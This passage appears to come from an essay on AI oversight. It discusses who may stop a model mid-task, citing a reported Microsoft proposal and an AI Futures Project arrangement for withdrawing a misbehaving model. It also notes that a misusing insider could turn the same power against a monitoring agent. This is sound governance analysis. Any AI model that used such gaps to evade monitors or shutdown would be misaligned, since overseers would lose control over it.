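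Even if a model follows the code perfectly, the question of who gives the order remains open. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The AI Futures Project describes a similar arrangement, in which a named person can withdraw a model from internal use on evidence of misbehaviour. This works well against a model that goes wrong, but an authorised person who is misusing the company's AI can use the same power to switch off the agent that monitors their project.
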